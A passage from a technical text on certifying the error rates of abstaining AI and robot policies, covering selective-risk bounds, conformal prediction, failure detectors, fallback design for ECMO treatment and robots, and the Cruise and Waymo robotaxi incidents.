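| Threshold | Executed cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound b | Result |
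|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 70 | 0 | 0% | 4.2% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 130 | 2 | 1.5% | 4.8% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 190 | 5 | 2.6% | 5.5% | Fail, so stop |
| 0.90 | 320 | 8 | 2.5% | 4.5% | Not tested |

The designer uses 0.97, although 0.90 would have passed on its own. Testing every threshold and keeping any that passed would give luck too many chances. If 20 thresholds were all too lax and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. (Real tests share cases, so they are not independent and the figure would be lower.)

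Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learn then Test* why stopping at the first failure solves this. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds the target only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ, however long the list is. This holds even though selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered.

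A designer can instead test all 20 thresholds by dividing δ among them, but certifying an error rate of at most 5% then takes 117 executed cases without an error for each threshold, compared with 59 when δ is undivided. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search and divide δ by the number of search steps, about 13 for 5,000 cases. They tested this method on a 93.5%-accurate image classifier with a strict δ of 0.001. For a target error rate of 1%, the chosen threshold accepted 78.6% of new test images, with an error rate of 0.92%. The error rate also stayed below the computed bound at the other five targets, from 2% to 6%.

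The first threshold on the list has to accept enough cases to have a chance of passing. In an image classification example with a target of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 cases. For a target of 5% at 95% confidence, a threshold must accept at least 59 cases. A designer can use a separate batch of data to judge where the list should start.

### How many cases a certificate needs

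With no errors in n executed cases, the bound simplifies to b = 1 − δ^(1/n), or roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Each observed error raises the number of cases needed to reach the same bound.

| Errors observed | Executed cases needed to certify 5% | Executed cases needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

Only held-out cases where the policy acts count toward certifying its error rate. If it acts in 10% of cases, certifying an error rate of at most 1% on those cases with 95% confidence takes about 2,990 held-out cases, even when the policy makes no errors.

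Separate certificates for rare actions require even more data. An ECMO policy can make eight kinds of change to its four knobs. To be 95% confident in all eight certificates together, a designer can divide δ by eight, which raises the requirement for each from 59 to 99 error-free changes. If the policy changes a knob in 5% of hours and the changes are spread evenly over the eight kinds, collecting 99 of each takes 15,840 hours of data. The ECMO records contain nearly 17,000 hours, but those hours are not independent.

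### Why one patient counts as one case

The binomial formula assumes that each case is drawn independently from the population. Successive hours of one child's treatment are not independent, because a policy that misjudges the child at noon will probably do so again at one o'clock.

Suppose a policy is wrong in every executed hour for 4% of children and right in every hour for the rest. If all children contribute the same number of hours, its error rate is 4%. The chance that a sample of 78 children includes none of the children it gets wrong is 0.96⁷⁸, or about 4%. The hospital would then see about 17,000 hours without an error. If it treated those hours as independent, it would certify an error rate below 0.02%, some 200 times lower than the true one.

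A valid calculation uses one result per patient. The designer could pick one executed hour at random from each child. If all 78 decisions were right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 3.8%. The designer could instead count a child as an error if any executed action was wrong. With no errors among the 78 children, the 3.8% bound would then apply to the share of children who would experience a wrong action during treatment. Either way, a single error raises the bound to 5.9%, and 78 children are too few to establish a bound of 1%.

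The children used for this test must not be in the training data. Holding out half of them leaves 39 for the test, and the bound with no errors rises to 7.4%. The ECMO study instead tested on each child a policy trained on all the others. This uses all 78 children but evaluates 78 slightly different policies, so the certificate applies only approximately to the final policy trained on everyone.

Like the limits derived from calibration, these certificates hold on average over all patients. If a behavior-cloned policy is tested only on records, they limit its disagreement with clinicians, not harm.

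### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out cases in a different way. It returns a set of plausible actions that includes the right one with a chosen probability. The basic version described by Angelopoulos and Bates works as follows for a policy that copies clinicians:

1. The designer chooses a miss rate α, such as 10%, and sets aside n calibration cases.
2. For each case, the designer computes a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the policy gave to the clinician's actual choice. A high score means the policy was badly wrong.
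3. The designer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff q.
4. For a new case, the set contains every action whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set contains every action with a probability of at least 0.30. Probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for "increase", "same" and "decrease" then give a set with one action, "increase". Probabilities of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07 give a set with two, "increase" and "same".

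The reasoning relies on exchangeability. If the new case could swap places with any calibration case, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It falls among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, and whenever it does, the set includes the clinician's choice. This holds for any policy and any score, but a bad score gives large sets that help nobody. (Researchers call the 90% "coverage", but it is not the coverage of a policy that abstains.)

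The conformal guarantee is an average over all cases, including those in which the system would abstain. Suppose a system acts only when the set contains one action, which happens in half of the cases. If 10% of all sets miss and all the misses fall in that half, 20% of the executed actions are wrong. A conformal miss rate of α therefore guarantees only that selective risk is at most α divided by the share of cases with one-action sets.

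KnowNo, an early robotic system described in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), avoided this problem with a guarantee that covers the robot and a person together. It was designed for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, with a language model proposing the next step. The robot acts if the conformal set contains one option and asks a person if it contains several. If the person always picks the right option when it is in the set, the robot and person together are right at least as often as the set includes the right option.

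KnowNo consistently reached the task completion rates its users specified, with 10% to 24% less human help than methods without a formal guarantee. KnowNo's guarantee covers the human-robot team, so the steps the robot takes alone can have a higher error rate. The guarantee also depends on people answering faithfully, and the calibration doesn't account for errors in the robot's perception or movements.

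### Thresholds set on successful runs

Failure detectors for robots often use conformal prediction with only successful runs, because failures are rare and varied. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a single policy trained to put a square on a peg failed in several ways, such as dropping the square too early or too late, tilting it, or never picking it up. A detector trained on some of these failures might not recognize the others.

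Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, first learns a score from successful demonstrations. In the best-performing version, a network learns to transform the robot's observations into random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. An observation that lands far from the center is unlike those in the demonstrations. The system then records scores during a separate set of successful runs and uses them to build a threshold that changes over the course of the task. They report that it detected failures faster and more accurately than earlier methods, in simulation and on real robots.

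The guarantee covers false alarms. If a new successful run is exchangeable with those used for calibration, the probability that it triggers an alarm is at most α. The guarantee does not extend to failed runs, because the calibration data contained none. For example, a detector that raised an alarm at random in 5% of runs would satisfy a 5% limit and miss 95% of failures.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of this gap in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. They trained imitation policies on two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and two real-robot tasks, retracting synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt. Their detector, FoMo-FD, learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change over a short period, given the movements the policy commands. It gives a high score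 when the actual change differs greatly from the expected one.

For each task, the researchers took the highest score from each of 19 successful runs and set α at 5%. With these scores sorted from lowest to highest, the rule selects position 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. With fewer than 19 runs, a 5% limit is impossible because the required position would be past the end of the list.

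The researchers then tested the detector on 80 successful runs and 320 failures of 20 kinds, once with a camera on the robot's wrist and once with a fixed camera. The last column, calculated from their results, assumes that 30% of runs fail.

| Camera | False alarms | Failures detected | Failure rate among runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 2.5% | 95.6% | 1.9% |
| Fixed | 0% | 46.2% | 18.7% |

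Both versions stayed within the same 5% limit on false alarms overall, but with the fixed camera, runs without an alarm would fail about ten times as often. The calibration does not control this failure rate (the last column), which is the selective risk for a policy that continues until an alarm stops it.

Even the wrist camera's detection rate depends on the mix of failures. The detector caught 98.7% of the 230 failures caused by deliberate interference, such as moving the tissue or freezing the camera image, and 87.8% of the 90 that the policies produced on their own. On average, it flagged a failure 0.98 seconds after it began, but took 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. A time-varying threshold like the one in FAIL-Detect eliminated the wrist camera's false alarms but lowered its detection rate to 87.5%.

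The 5% limit also applies only to the average false alarm rate over all the sets of 19 runs the researchers might have collected. Any particular threshold has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of an actual false alarm rate above 5%, and a 14% chance of one above 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the researchers would need 59 successful runs per task, the same number as for an error-free certificate.

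### Selecting diagnoses under an error budget

Some conformal methods limit errors among the cases on which a system acts. *Act or Defer* (Ying Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik, 2026, under review) presents StratCP, which does this for medical diagnoses. StratCP uses an existing model's output to divide patients into two groups.

For each possible diagnosis, StratCP compares a new patient's score with those of calibration patients whose true diagnosis is known, and computes a p-value that is small when a wrong diagnosis would rarely score as high. It then selects the first group, the patients who get an immediate decision, so that the false discovery rate (the expected share of wrong diagnoses among those selected) stays within a set limit, such as 5%.

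StratCP defers the rest to a clinician or further tests and gives each deferred patient a conformal set of possible diagnoses. Deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average, so sets built with a cutoff calibrated on everyone would miss the true diagnosis too often. StratCP therefore recalibrates using only the calibration patients that the same rule would have deferred. It can also use medical guidelines to favor sets of related diagnoses, such as neighboring stages of a disease, to help clinicians choose a sensible next test.

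The researchers tested StratCP on retinal images and on tissue slides from brain tumors, with a 5% error budget.

| Task | StratCP | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing 39 eye conditions | 119.2 patients selected, 4.8% wrong | Standard conformal prediction: 97.5 selected, 4.0% wrong |
| Identifying tumors with an IDH mutation | 4.6% wrong | Standard conformal prediction: 9.6% wrong |
| Predicting survival of at least 18 months | 95.4% right | Threshold on the model's top prediction: 77.7% right |

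In the mutation result, standard conformal prediction had an error rate nearly twice the budget among the patients it selected, which shows the weakness of controlling only the average error over all patients. On the survival task, StratCP selected an average of 36.6 patients, while a standard conformal selection rule selected 2.1. These are averages over repeated tests, and a single batch of patients can exceed the budget.

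StratCP suits diagnosis better than hourly treatment decisions. In diagnosis, each patient contributes one case, and a molecular test or an expert can establish the right answer whether or not the system acted. An ECMO recommendation has no comparable test, and the hospital needs it before the next hour's patients are known. StratCP also requires labeled calibration data from the setting where it will be used.

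### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. For an imitation policy, there are three common ways for this to fail:

- **A new hospital** may treat sicker or younger patients, or measure the same variables with different equipment.
- **A change in practice** alters the right answer for the same patient, as when clinicians adopt a lower oxygen target.
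- **The policy's own actions** lead to situations that the demonstrators' records don't contain, and errors can add up over an episode.

The third problem affects any threshold set on demonstrations alone, so Huang, Cai and colleagues calibrated on runs of the policy itself. Their detector's median scores were 2.2% to 8.4% lower on successful policy runs than on expert demonstrations. This difference is small but could be larger for other policies. The fallback also affects which situations the policy encounters, so the calibration runs should include it.

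If only the mix of patients has changed, a designer can reweight the calibration cases. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, half of the calibration cases are infants and half are adults, but infants make up only 5% of new patients. Each infant gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and each adult a weight of 1.9, and the designer computes the conformal cutoff from the weighted scores. Uneven weights reduce the effective number of cases, here from 1,000 to about 550.

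Reweighting requires descriptions of the new patients but not their outcomes, so abstention does not interfere with it. It assumes that the right action for a given description is unchanged, so it can't handle changes in clinical practice. It also can't represent kinds of patients who are missing from the calibration data. The ECMO records exclude children with congenital heart disease, so reweighting the other 78 children can't certify a policy for that group.

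A designer can also collect calibration cases under the changes they expect. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, did this for SAFE, the detector that predicts failure from a robot policy's internal features. They added distracting objects to scenes, reworded instructions, ran the policy again and labeled each run as a success or failure. They used these runs to train the detector and set its threshold. The table compares the two versions of the detector under new conditions, using the area under the curve of detected failures against false alarms as α varies from 0.1 to 0.9.

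| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|
| pi0, simulation | 0.327 | 0.447 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.594 | 0.801 |
| pi0, real robot | 0.263 | 0.381 |
| pi0-FAST, real robot | 0.550 | 0.666 |

Every gain except the one on OpenVLA was statistically significant. The detectors were still weak on the real robot with pi0. SAFECAST had an F1 score of 0.54 and SAFE had 0.41, while predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes, and that performance may fall under changes they did not include. SAFECAST needs no feedback during use, but someone has to run and label the altered attempts in advance. A hospital can't alter its patients to produce such data, though it could collect records from other hospitals.

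### Updating the threshold during use

When conditions change unexpectedly, the system needs new labels. The simplest update gives more weight to recent cases or discards old ones. Angelopoulos and Bates show that if every calibration case differs from the new one by a distance ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, the miss rate rises by at most 2ε. A distance of 0.05 could therefore raise a miss rate from 10% to 20%. In their weather-forecasting example, a window of recent cases recovered quickly from an abrupt change, but they could not state a formal limit because nobody can measure ε in practice.

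Online conformal methods adjust the cutoff after every case instead:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + γ(errₜ − α)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right action and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss raises the cutoff by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a hit lowers it by 0.001. The two balance when one set in ten misses. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

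average miss rate = α + (qₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ − q₁) / (γT),

where the first q in the fraction is the cutoff after the last update. Since q cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1, the average is within about 0.01 of α after 10,000 cases, whatever happens to the patients or the practice. This is an average over time, however. Many misses just after a sudden change can be offset by excessive caution later, which doesn't help the patients treated in between.

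The update also requires errₜ for every case, but an abstaining system does not always observe it. The definition of an error determines what the system observes.

| Definition of an error | When the system acts | When it defers to a clinician | When it uses a no-op |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician would have chosen differently | Unknown without a review | Known | Unknown without a review |
| The proposed action would have harmed the patient | Partly known from the outcome | Unknown; the outcome reflects the clinician's action | Unknown; the outcome reflects inaction |

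Ignoring the missing cases can leave the threshold stuck. Suppose a system learns only from the outcomes of executed actions, and a run of errors raises its threshold to 0.99. It then gets no evidence about actions with a confidence of 0.95, so it cannot detect that they have become safe again. A system that learns only from deferrals cannot detect when its confident actions no longer match what clinicians do.

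Random reviews can compensate for missing labels. If every case has a known probability π of review, the system can update only after a review and multiply the step by 1/π. The average adjustment is then the same as if every case had a label, but with π = 0.1 each step is ten times as large and the cutoff fluctuates more. ConformalDAgger, which Michelle Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), uses an update of this kind for robots that learn from an expert during use. The robot computes a range of plausible actions, asks the expert when the range is too wide, and adjusts the range when the expert provides an action. If the expert changes strategy, the resulting misses widen the range and lead to more requests. This adjustment works only if the expert sometimes provides an action even when the robot is confident.

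In a hospital, clinicians can review a proposed action without anyone carrying it out, which avoids testing doubtful actions on patients. But reviews take time to accumulate. If clinicians reviewed one randomly chosen executed recommendation per patient after a change in practice, they would need 59 patients without an error to certify a 5% limit again, which is three quarters of the number of children in the ECMO data set.

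## What the system does when it abstains

A threshold set on held-out cases limits errors among the actions a policy executes. When the policy abstains, the outcome depends on the fallback. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) criticizes the designers of earlier robot systems for assuming that the fallback, such as handing control to a person, was always safe. Its counterexample is a delivery drone that lands whenever its vision becomes unreliable, and so may come down in a tree or on a busy road.

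### Requirements on a fallback

A fallback has to meet three requirements. Its expected loss must be known, at least roughly, and be lower than that of the doubtful action. The system must be able to reach it from the present state. The fallback must stay safe until a person or a better policy takes over.

| Fallback | Expected loss | Can the system reach it? | How long does it stay safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
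| Leave the controls unchanged | Low in a steady situation, high in a worsening one | Always | Until the situation changes |
| Return to a standard protocol | Often known from past use, but mainly for typical cases | Only if the present settings are close enough to change safely | While the protocol covers the case |
| Switch to a simpler policy | Measurable in advance | Usually at once | While conditions suit the simpler policy |
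| Stop | Depends on where the machine stops and what it is holding | Only with enough room to stop | Until it obstructs someone |
| Retreat to an earlier safe state | Depends on whether the surroundings are still as they were | Only if the way back is clear | Until the surroundings change |

None of these fallbacks meets every requirement in every state, so the fallback loss in Chow's rule, F(s), should be the lowest loss among the fallbacks the system can reach in state s. A better fallback lowers F(s), which means the system should abstain more often. In the earlier example, holding the settings of an unstable patient had a loss of 4 and a wrong action had a loss of 20, which gave a threshold of 0.80. If a clinician can take over within minutes at a loss of 1.5, the threshold rises to 0.925.

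### When holding the settings does harm

The safety of a no-op depends on how the patient's condition is changing. Suppose an ECMO policy's confidence is too low to act for two children, so the system leaves both oxygen supplies unchanged. One child's oxygen saturation has stayed at 96% for six hours, and another hour at the same settings does no harm. The other child's saturation has fallen from 95% to 92% to 89% in two hours. At that rate it will be 86% after another hour and 83% after two, so leaving the settings unchanged withholds treatment while the child deteriorates.

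Holding can also lead to more holding, because as the child's saturation falls, fewer hours in the training records resemble the child's condition. The policy's confidence may then stay low, and the system may abstain again. A correct adjustment would have brought the child back toward conditions that are more common in those records.

Low confidence and danger often coincide. Clinicians keep most patients stable most of the time, so the records contain few hours of rapid deterioration for a policy to learn from. Fisch and colleagues found a similar pattern in lung cancer diagnosis.

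The average harm of a no-op is therefore a poor guide to its harm when the system uses it. The table gives an invented example covering 1,000 hours of treatment.

| | Stable patients | Unstable patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Loss from holding for one hour | 1 | 4 | 1.3 on average |
| Hours in which the policy abstains | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Total loss from those holds | 45 | 240 | 285 |

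Holding has an average loss of 1.3 over all hours, but about 2.7 (285/105) over the 105 hours in which the system holds. A designer who used 1.3 would set the threshold at 0.935, well above the 0.80 that suits an unstable patient.

Hospital records can make holding the current settings look safer than it is, because clinicians tend to leave settings alone when they judge that the patient can tolerate it. The outcomes in those cases don't show what happens when a program holds the settings because it can't tell what to do.

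### Limiting the harm of a hold

A time limit prevents one abstention from turning into many hours without treatment. For a falling measurement, the designer can estimate the limit as

longest hold = (present value − lowest acceptable value) / rate of fall − response time.

Suppose saturation is 89% and falling by 3 points an hour, and the clinicians' lowest acceptable value for this child is 83%. The child will reach that value in two hours. If a clinician needs half an hour to arrive and the treatment needs another half hour to work, the system can hold for at most one hour. If saturation is falling by 6 points an hour, that limit is zero and the system should call someone immediately. The formula gives no limit for a steady patient, but the designer still needs to set one because the trend may change. A policy that makes one decision an hour also needs a separate monitor that checks more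 often.

Every abstention should also produce a signal, so that staff don't mistake it for a recommendation to change nothing. In the example, the policy abstains about once every ten hours per patient, so a unit with ten patients would get about one signal an hour. An urgent alarm each time would interrupt staff for the 45 harmless holds as well as the 60 dangerous ones. For a stable patient, a message on the screen may be enough.

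The designer can also choose a different fallback for each state. If saturation is steady and in the normal range, the system holds for a limited time. If it is falling, the system calls a clinician at once and holds only until the clinician arrives. If it is below the lowest acceptable value, staff start the hospital's standard protocol. The choice should depend on direct measurements, such as saturation and its trend, because the policy's confidence is already in doubt.

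Switching safely to a protocol may be hard from the settings the policy has chosen. Suppose the policy has gradually raised the oxygen concentration of the supplied gas from 50% to 80%, and the protocol starts at 50%. Switching immediately would cut the concentration by 30 percentage points, which may be riskier than the doubtful action. These remedies follow from the three requirements, but the ECMO studies described earlier did not test them.

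### Switching to a simpler policy

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) reports an early experiment with a simpler policy as the fallback. It studies Pensieve, a program that chooses the picture quality of each few seconds of streamed video. Pensieve learned by reinforcement learning, from rewards instead of demonstrations, so the study is evidence about fallbacks but not about imitation. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that had performed well on many kinds of networks. It can take over at any point in a video, and its performance can be measured beforehand.

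The researchers used two sets of recorded mobile network speeds and four synthetic ones. Pensieve always outperformed Buffer-Based on the kind of network it was trained on. On other networks it was usually worse than Buffer-Based, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

Rotman and colleagues then compared three signals for switching to Buffer-Based. The first detected network conditions unlike those in training. The second measured disagreement among five policies about the next action, and the third measured disagreement among five networks that predict future reward. To compare the signals fairly, they set the thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well in conditions like those in training.

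That performance was better than Buffer-Based but worse than Pensieve alone, because the system sometimes switched unnecessarily. Across the 30 combinations of mismatched training and test networks, all three versions improved on Pensieve's average, median and worst results. The version that detected unfamiliar conditions had the best average and worst-case results. The version that used disagreement among policies did much worse, with an average result below that of random choices.

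Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five policies had learned different good strategies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions. To match the other signals' performance in those conditions, the system had to allow more disagreement before switching to the fallback, and it missed many real problems as a result. A good fallback helped little when the signal for using it was poor. Errors here led to stalled or blurry video, and the results don't show whether a simple medical rule would be a safe default.

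### Keeping a safe state within reach

To make sure the system can reach its fallback, Sinha and colleagues use model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead with a model of how the machine moves, executes the first step and plans again. The designer first identifies a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without the sensor information that may fail. For the drone, these are the states in which it is at rest on the ground, away from the road.

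The controller then repeats the following steps:

1. It makes a normal plan toward the goal and an escape plan that ends in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. The escape plan must work for every disturbance and estimation error within stated limits.
2. It requires both plans to begin with the same action, and executes that action.
3. If a monitor then detects that the vision system has become unreliable, the controller follows the rest of the escape plan, using only measurements that are still reliable.

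Because the plans share their first action, taking a step toward the goal never invalidates the escape plan. Having to keep an escape plan also changes how the machine behaves before anything goes wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road with safe landing areas on both sides. It slowed down and stayed within reach of the near side until it found a plan that would get it safely to the far side. A comparison controller, which looked for an escape only after its vision had failed, crashed in the road.

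Both drone simulations used a perfect monitor. The researchers tested a realistic one on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, where the fallback was to brake to a stop. The vision network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the tests added rain, snow and darkness. The monitor's threshold came from 100 calibration runs. For this method, the probability of a safe run is at least

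1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − d,

where δ is the chosen risk level, n is the number of calibration runs with a vision failure, and d, between 0 and 1, measures how much the failures met in use differ from those in calibration. With δ = 0.04, n = 99 and d = 0, the limit is 95%. If d is 0.10, it falls to 85%.

In 900 test runs, the rate of missed failures stayed within the predicted limit at every risk level. When the researchers set the total allowed risk at 10%, the aircraft never left the permitted part of the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

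The aircraft's safety condition covered only its distance from the center line. A stopped aircraft therefore counted as safe indefinitely, although on a real runway it could block another plane. The method also has no procedure for returning to normal operation after the monitor triggers, so someone else has to take over.

A hospital could borrow the idea of restricting normal actions to keep the fallback available. If clinicians consider it safe to change an oxygen setting by 10 points an hour, a policy that stays within 10 points of the protocol's setting can always return to it within an hour. The formal guarantee would not apply, because it requires a model that bounds how the controlled system can respond to each action, and nobody has such a model for a critically ill child.

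### Returning to an earlier state

A robot arm can sometimes recover from a failed step by moving back and trying again. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) adds this fallback to imitation policies that plan many movements at a time. Before deployment, a vision-language model processes videos of the demonstrations and marks moments that would make good restart points, such as just after the gripper has closed on an object. The system stores the policy's internal features for these moments.

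During a task, the system compares the current features with the stored ones to find which restart point the robot passed most recently. It also compares successive plans, much as STAC does. If the plans differ by more than a threshold set on ten successful runs, the arm returns to the joint positions it had at that restart point. The system then deletes the old plan, and the policy starts again from there.

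The researchers tested the system on six two-armed tasks, such as placing a hammer in a drawer, with 20 attempts per task and condition. In the disturbed condition, an operator interfered, for example by moving an object or reopening a drawer, until part of the task visibly failed. The table shows average success rates for one policy type, ACT.

| System | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 66.7% | 18.3% |
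| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Rewind-IL with the FAIL-Detect detector | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Rewind-IL, but moving back only until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Where the robot returned to mattered more than which detector it used. Moving back until the alarm cleared was hardly better than having no fallback. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the robot stopping at a point on the path that had led to the failure. The alarm clearing therefore does not by itself show that the robot is in a good state to resume.

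The disturbed condition favors a system that retries, because the operator stopped interfering after the failure. The undisturbed gain of 13.3 points is a better estimate of the benefit in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues also report an increase from 56.7% to 73.3% on three simulated tasks, but two of the baseline rates are 55% of 50 attempts, which would be 27.5 successes, so those figures need checking.

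Rewind-IL's recovery has limits. The arm moves directly back to the restart point, which was safe in these tasks because nothing stood in the way. For crowded spaces, Zheng and colleagues suggest retracing the recorded movements or using a motion planner. If an alarm occurs before the robot has passed any restart point, the system has nowhere to return to and executes the policy's next action anyway. Returning the arm also doesn't undo changes to the objects around it, such as a broken glass. The researchers propose checking the scene before a retry as future work.

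### Correcting the action

*TAIL-Safe* replaces a doubtful action with a nearby one instead of moving back. It trains a function, Q, to estimate the lowest safety margin during the rest of an attempt. The margin depends on whether the camera can see the object, whether the object looks as it did in the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. The training data came from about 500 runs of the policy per task in a visual simulation of the robot's workspace, and about 40% of those runs failed.

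If Q is zero or higher, the robot executes the policy's action. If Q is negative, the system changes the action in small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest, until Q is no longer negative. It halts if ten steps are not enough.

On two tasks with objects moved by up to 5 cm and rotated by up to 30°, the policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of attempts. With *TAIL-Safe*, all 200 simulated attempts and all 50 real attempts at each task succeeded. After 50 successes in 50 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The size of the improvement is also approximate, because some baseline rates, such as 25.0% of 50 attempts, don't correspond to a whole number of successes.

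A function that detects unsafe states well may still be poor at recovering from them. Another learned safety function identified unsafe states almost as well as the one in *TAIL-Safe*, with an AUROC of 0.987 compared with 0.999, but its corrections succeeded only 6.9% of the time, as judged by a reference version of Q. In unsafe states, small changes to the action barely affected the function's value, so it gave no indication of how to correct the action. *TAIL-Safe* instead trains its function to decrease with distance from actions that had worked.

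Q's developers call its ECE of 0.37 reasonable, but that is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The system still worked because it needs only the sign of Q to be right, but the error makes Q unsuitable as the probability c in Chow's rule.

*TAIL-Safe* also uses the same function, Q, to detect a problem and to correct it. If an object is more than 5 cm from its usual place, Q becomes unreliable, and so do the corrections based on it. The drone's detection and escape plan are less likely to fail together in this way because the plan doesn't use the vision system that the monitor has rejected.

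### Stopping in traffic

Two incidents with driverless cars in San Francisco show how the usual fallbacks can fail on public roads. They are relevant here however the companies trained their driving software.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. In a recall notice to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration the following month, Cruise reported that its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over to get out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet. It should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane. A system that chooses its fallback based on the state must identify that state correctly, and it may be least able to do so just after something has gone wrong.

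Waymo's robotaxis caused trouble by staying in place on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes they asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed and waited until they got an answer.

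This fallback works well when one car asks and someone answers within seconds. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m. and that answers took longer than normal. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo had 829 vehicles operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that the total also includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it is not a count of failures at dark signals.

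The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) count 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters and public transit. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The hotline, which was supposed to help remove stranded cars, was thus overloaded at the same time as the remote workers.

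SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. It also thinks its count is too low, because staff gave emergency work priority over paperwork. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves, while the city documented at least four.

The harm from an abstention here depended on how many other cars were abstaining. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. If five requests arrive each minute, cars usually get an answer quickly. If 200 cars ask at once, the last one waits ten minutes. Testing each car separately would not reveal this, because F(s) rises with the length of the queue. According to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could require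 moving particular cars first.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request fewer confirmations. In terms of Chow's rule, the cars now act more often when the penalty for abstaining is higher. Neither of Waymo's documents reports how often a remote worker told a car to keep waiting, so we can't judge how much protection the omitted checks had provided.

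## Long runs of decisions and requests for the demonstrator's help

The guarantees described so far limit the share of executed actions that are wrong. A patient on ECMO receives many actions in a row, so even a low share can mean several errors per patient. The records of the 78 children average 215 hours, over which a policy with four controls makes 860 decisions. If 10% of those decisions are changes and 5% of the changes are wrong, about four of the average patient's 86 changes are wrong.

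If the errors were independent, a patient would have a 1.2% chance (0.95⁸⁶) of receiving no wrong changes. Real errors probably cluster in certain patients. Clustering would not change the average, but more patients would receive none and some would receive far more than four.

To keep the chance of any wrong change during a treatment below 5%, a designer could divide 5% by 86 and require an error rate of at most 0.058% per change. Certifying that rate takes about 5,150 independent changes without an error. Testing whole treatments requires fewer independent cases, since 59 children without a single wrong change would certify the same 5% limit per child. A policy that gets 5% of its changes wrong would be very unlikely to pass this test. However, the test would cover only situations that clinicians' decisions had produced.

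### Compounding errors

A policy's mistakes affect which situations it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. A policy that errs with probability ε in situations the demonstrator meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps.

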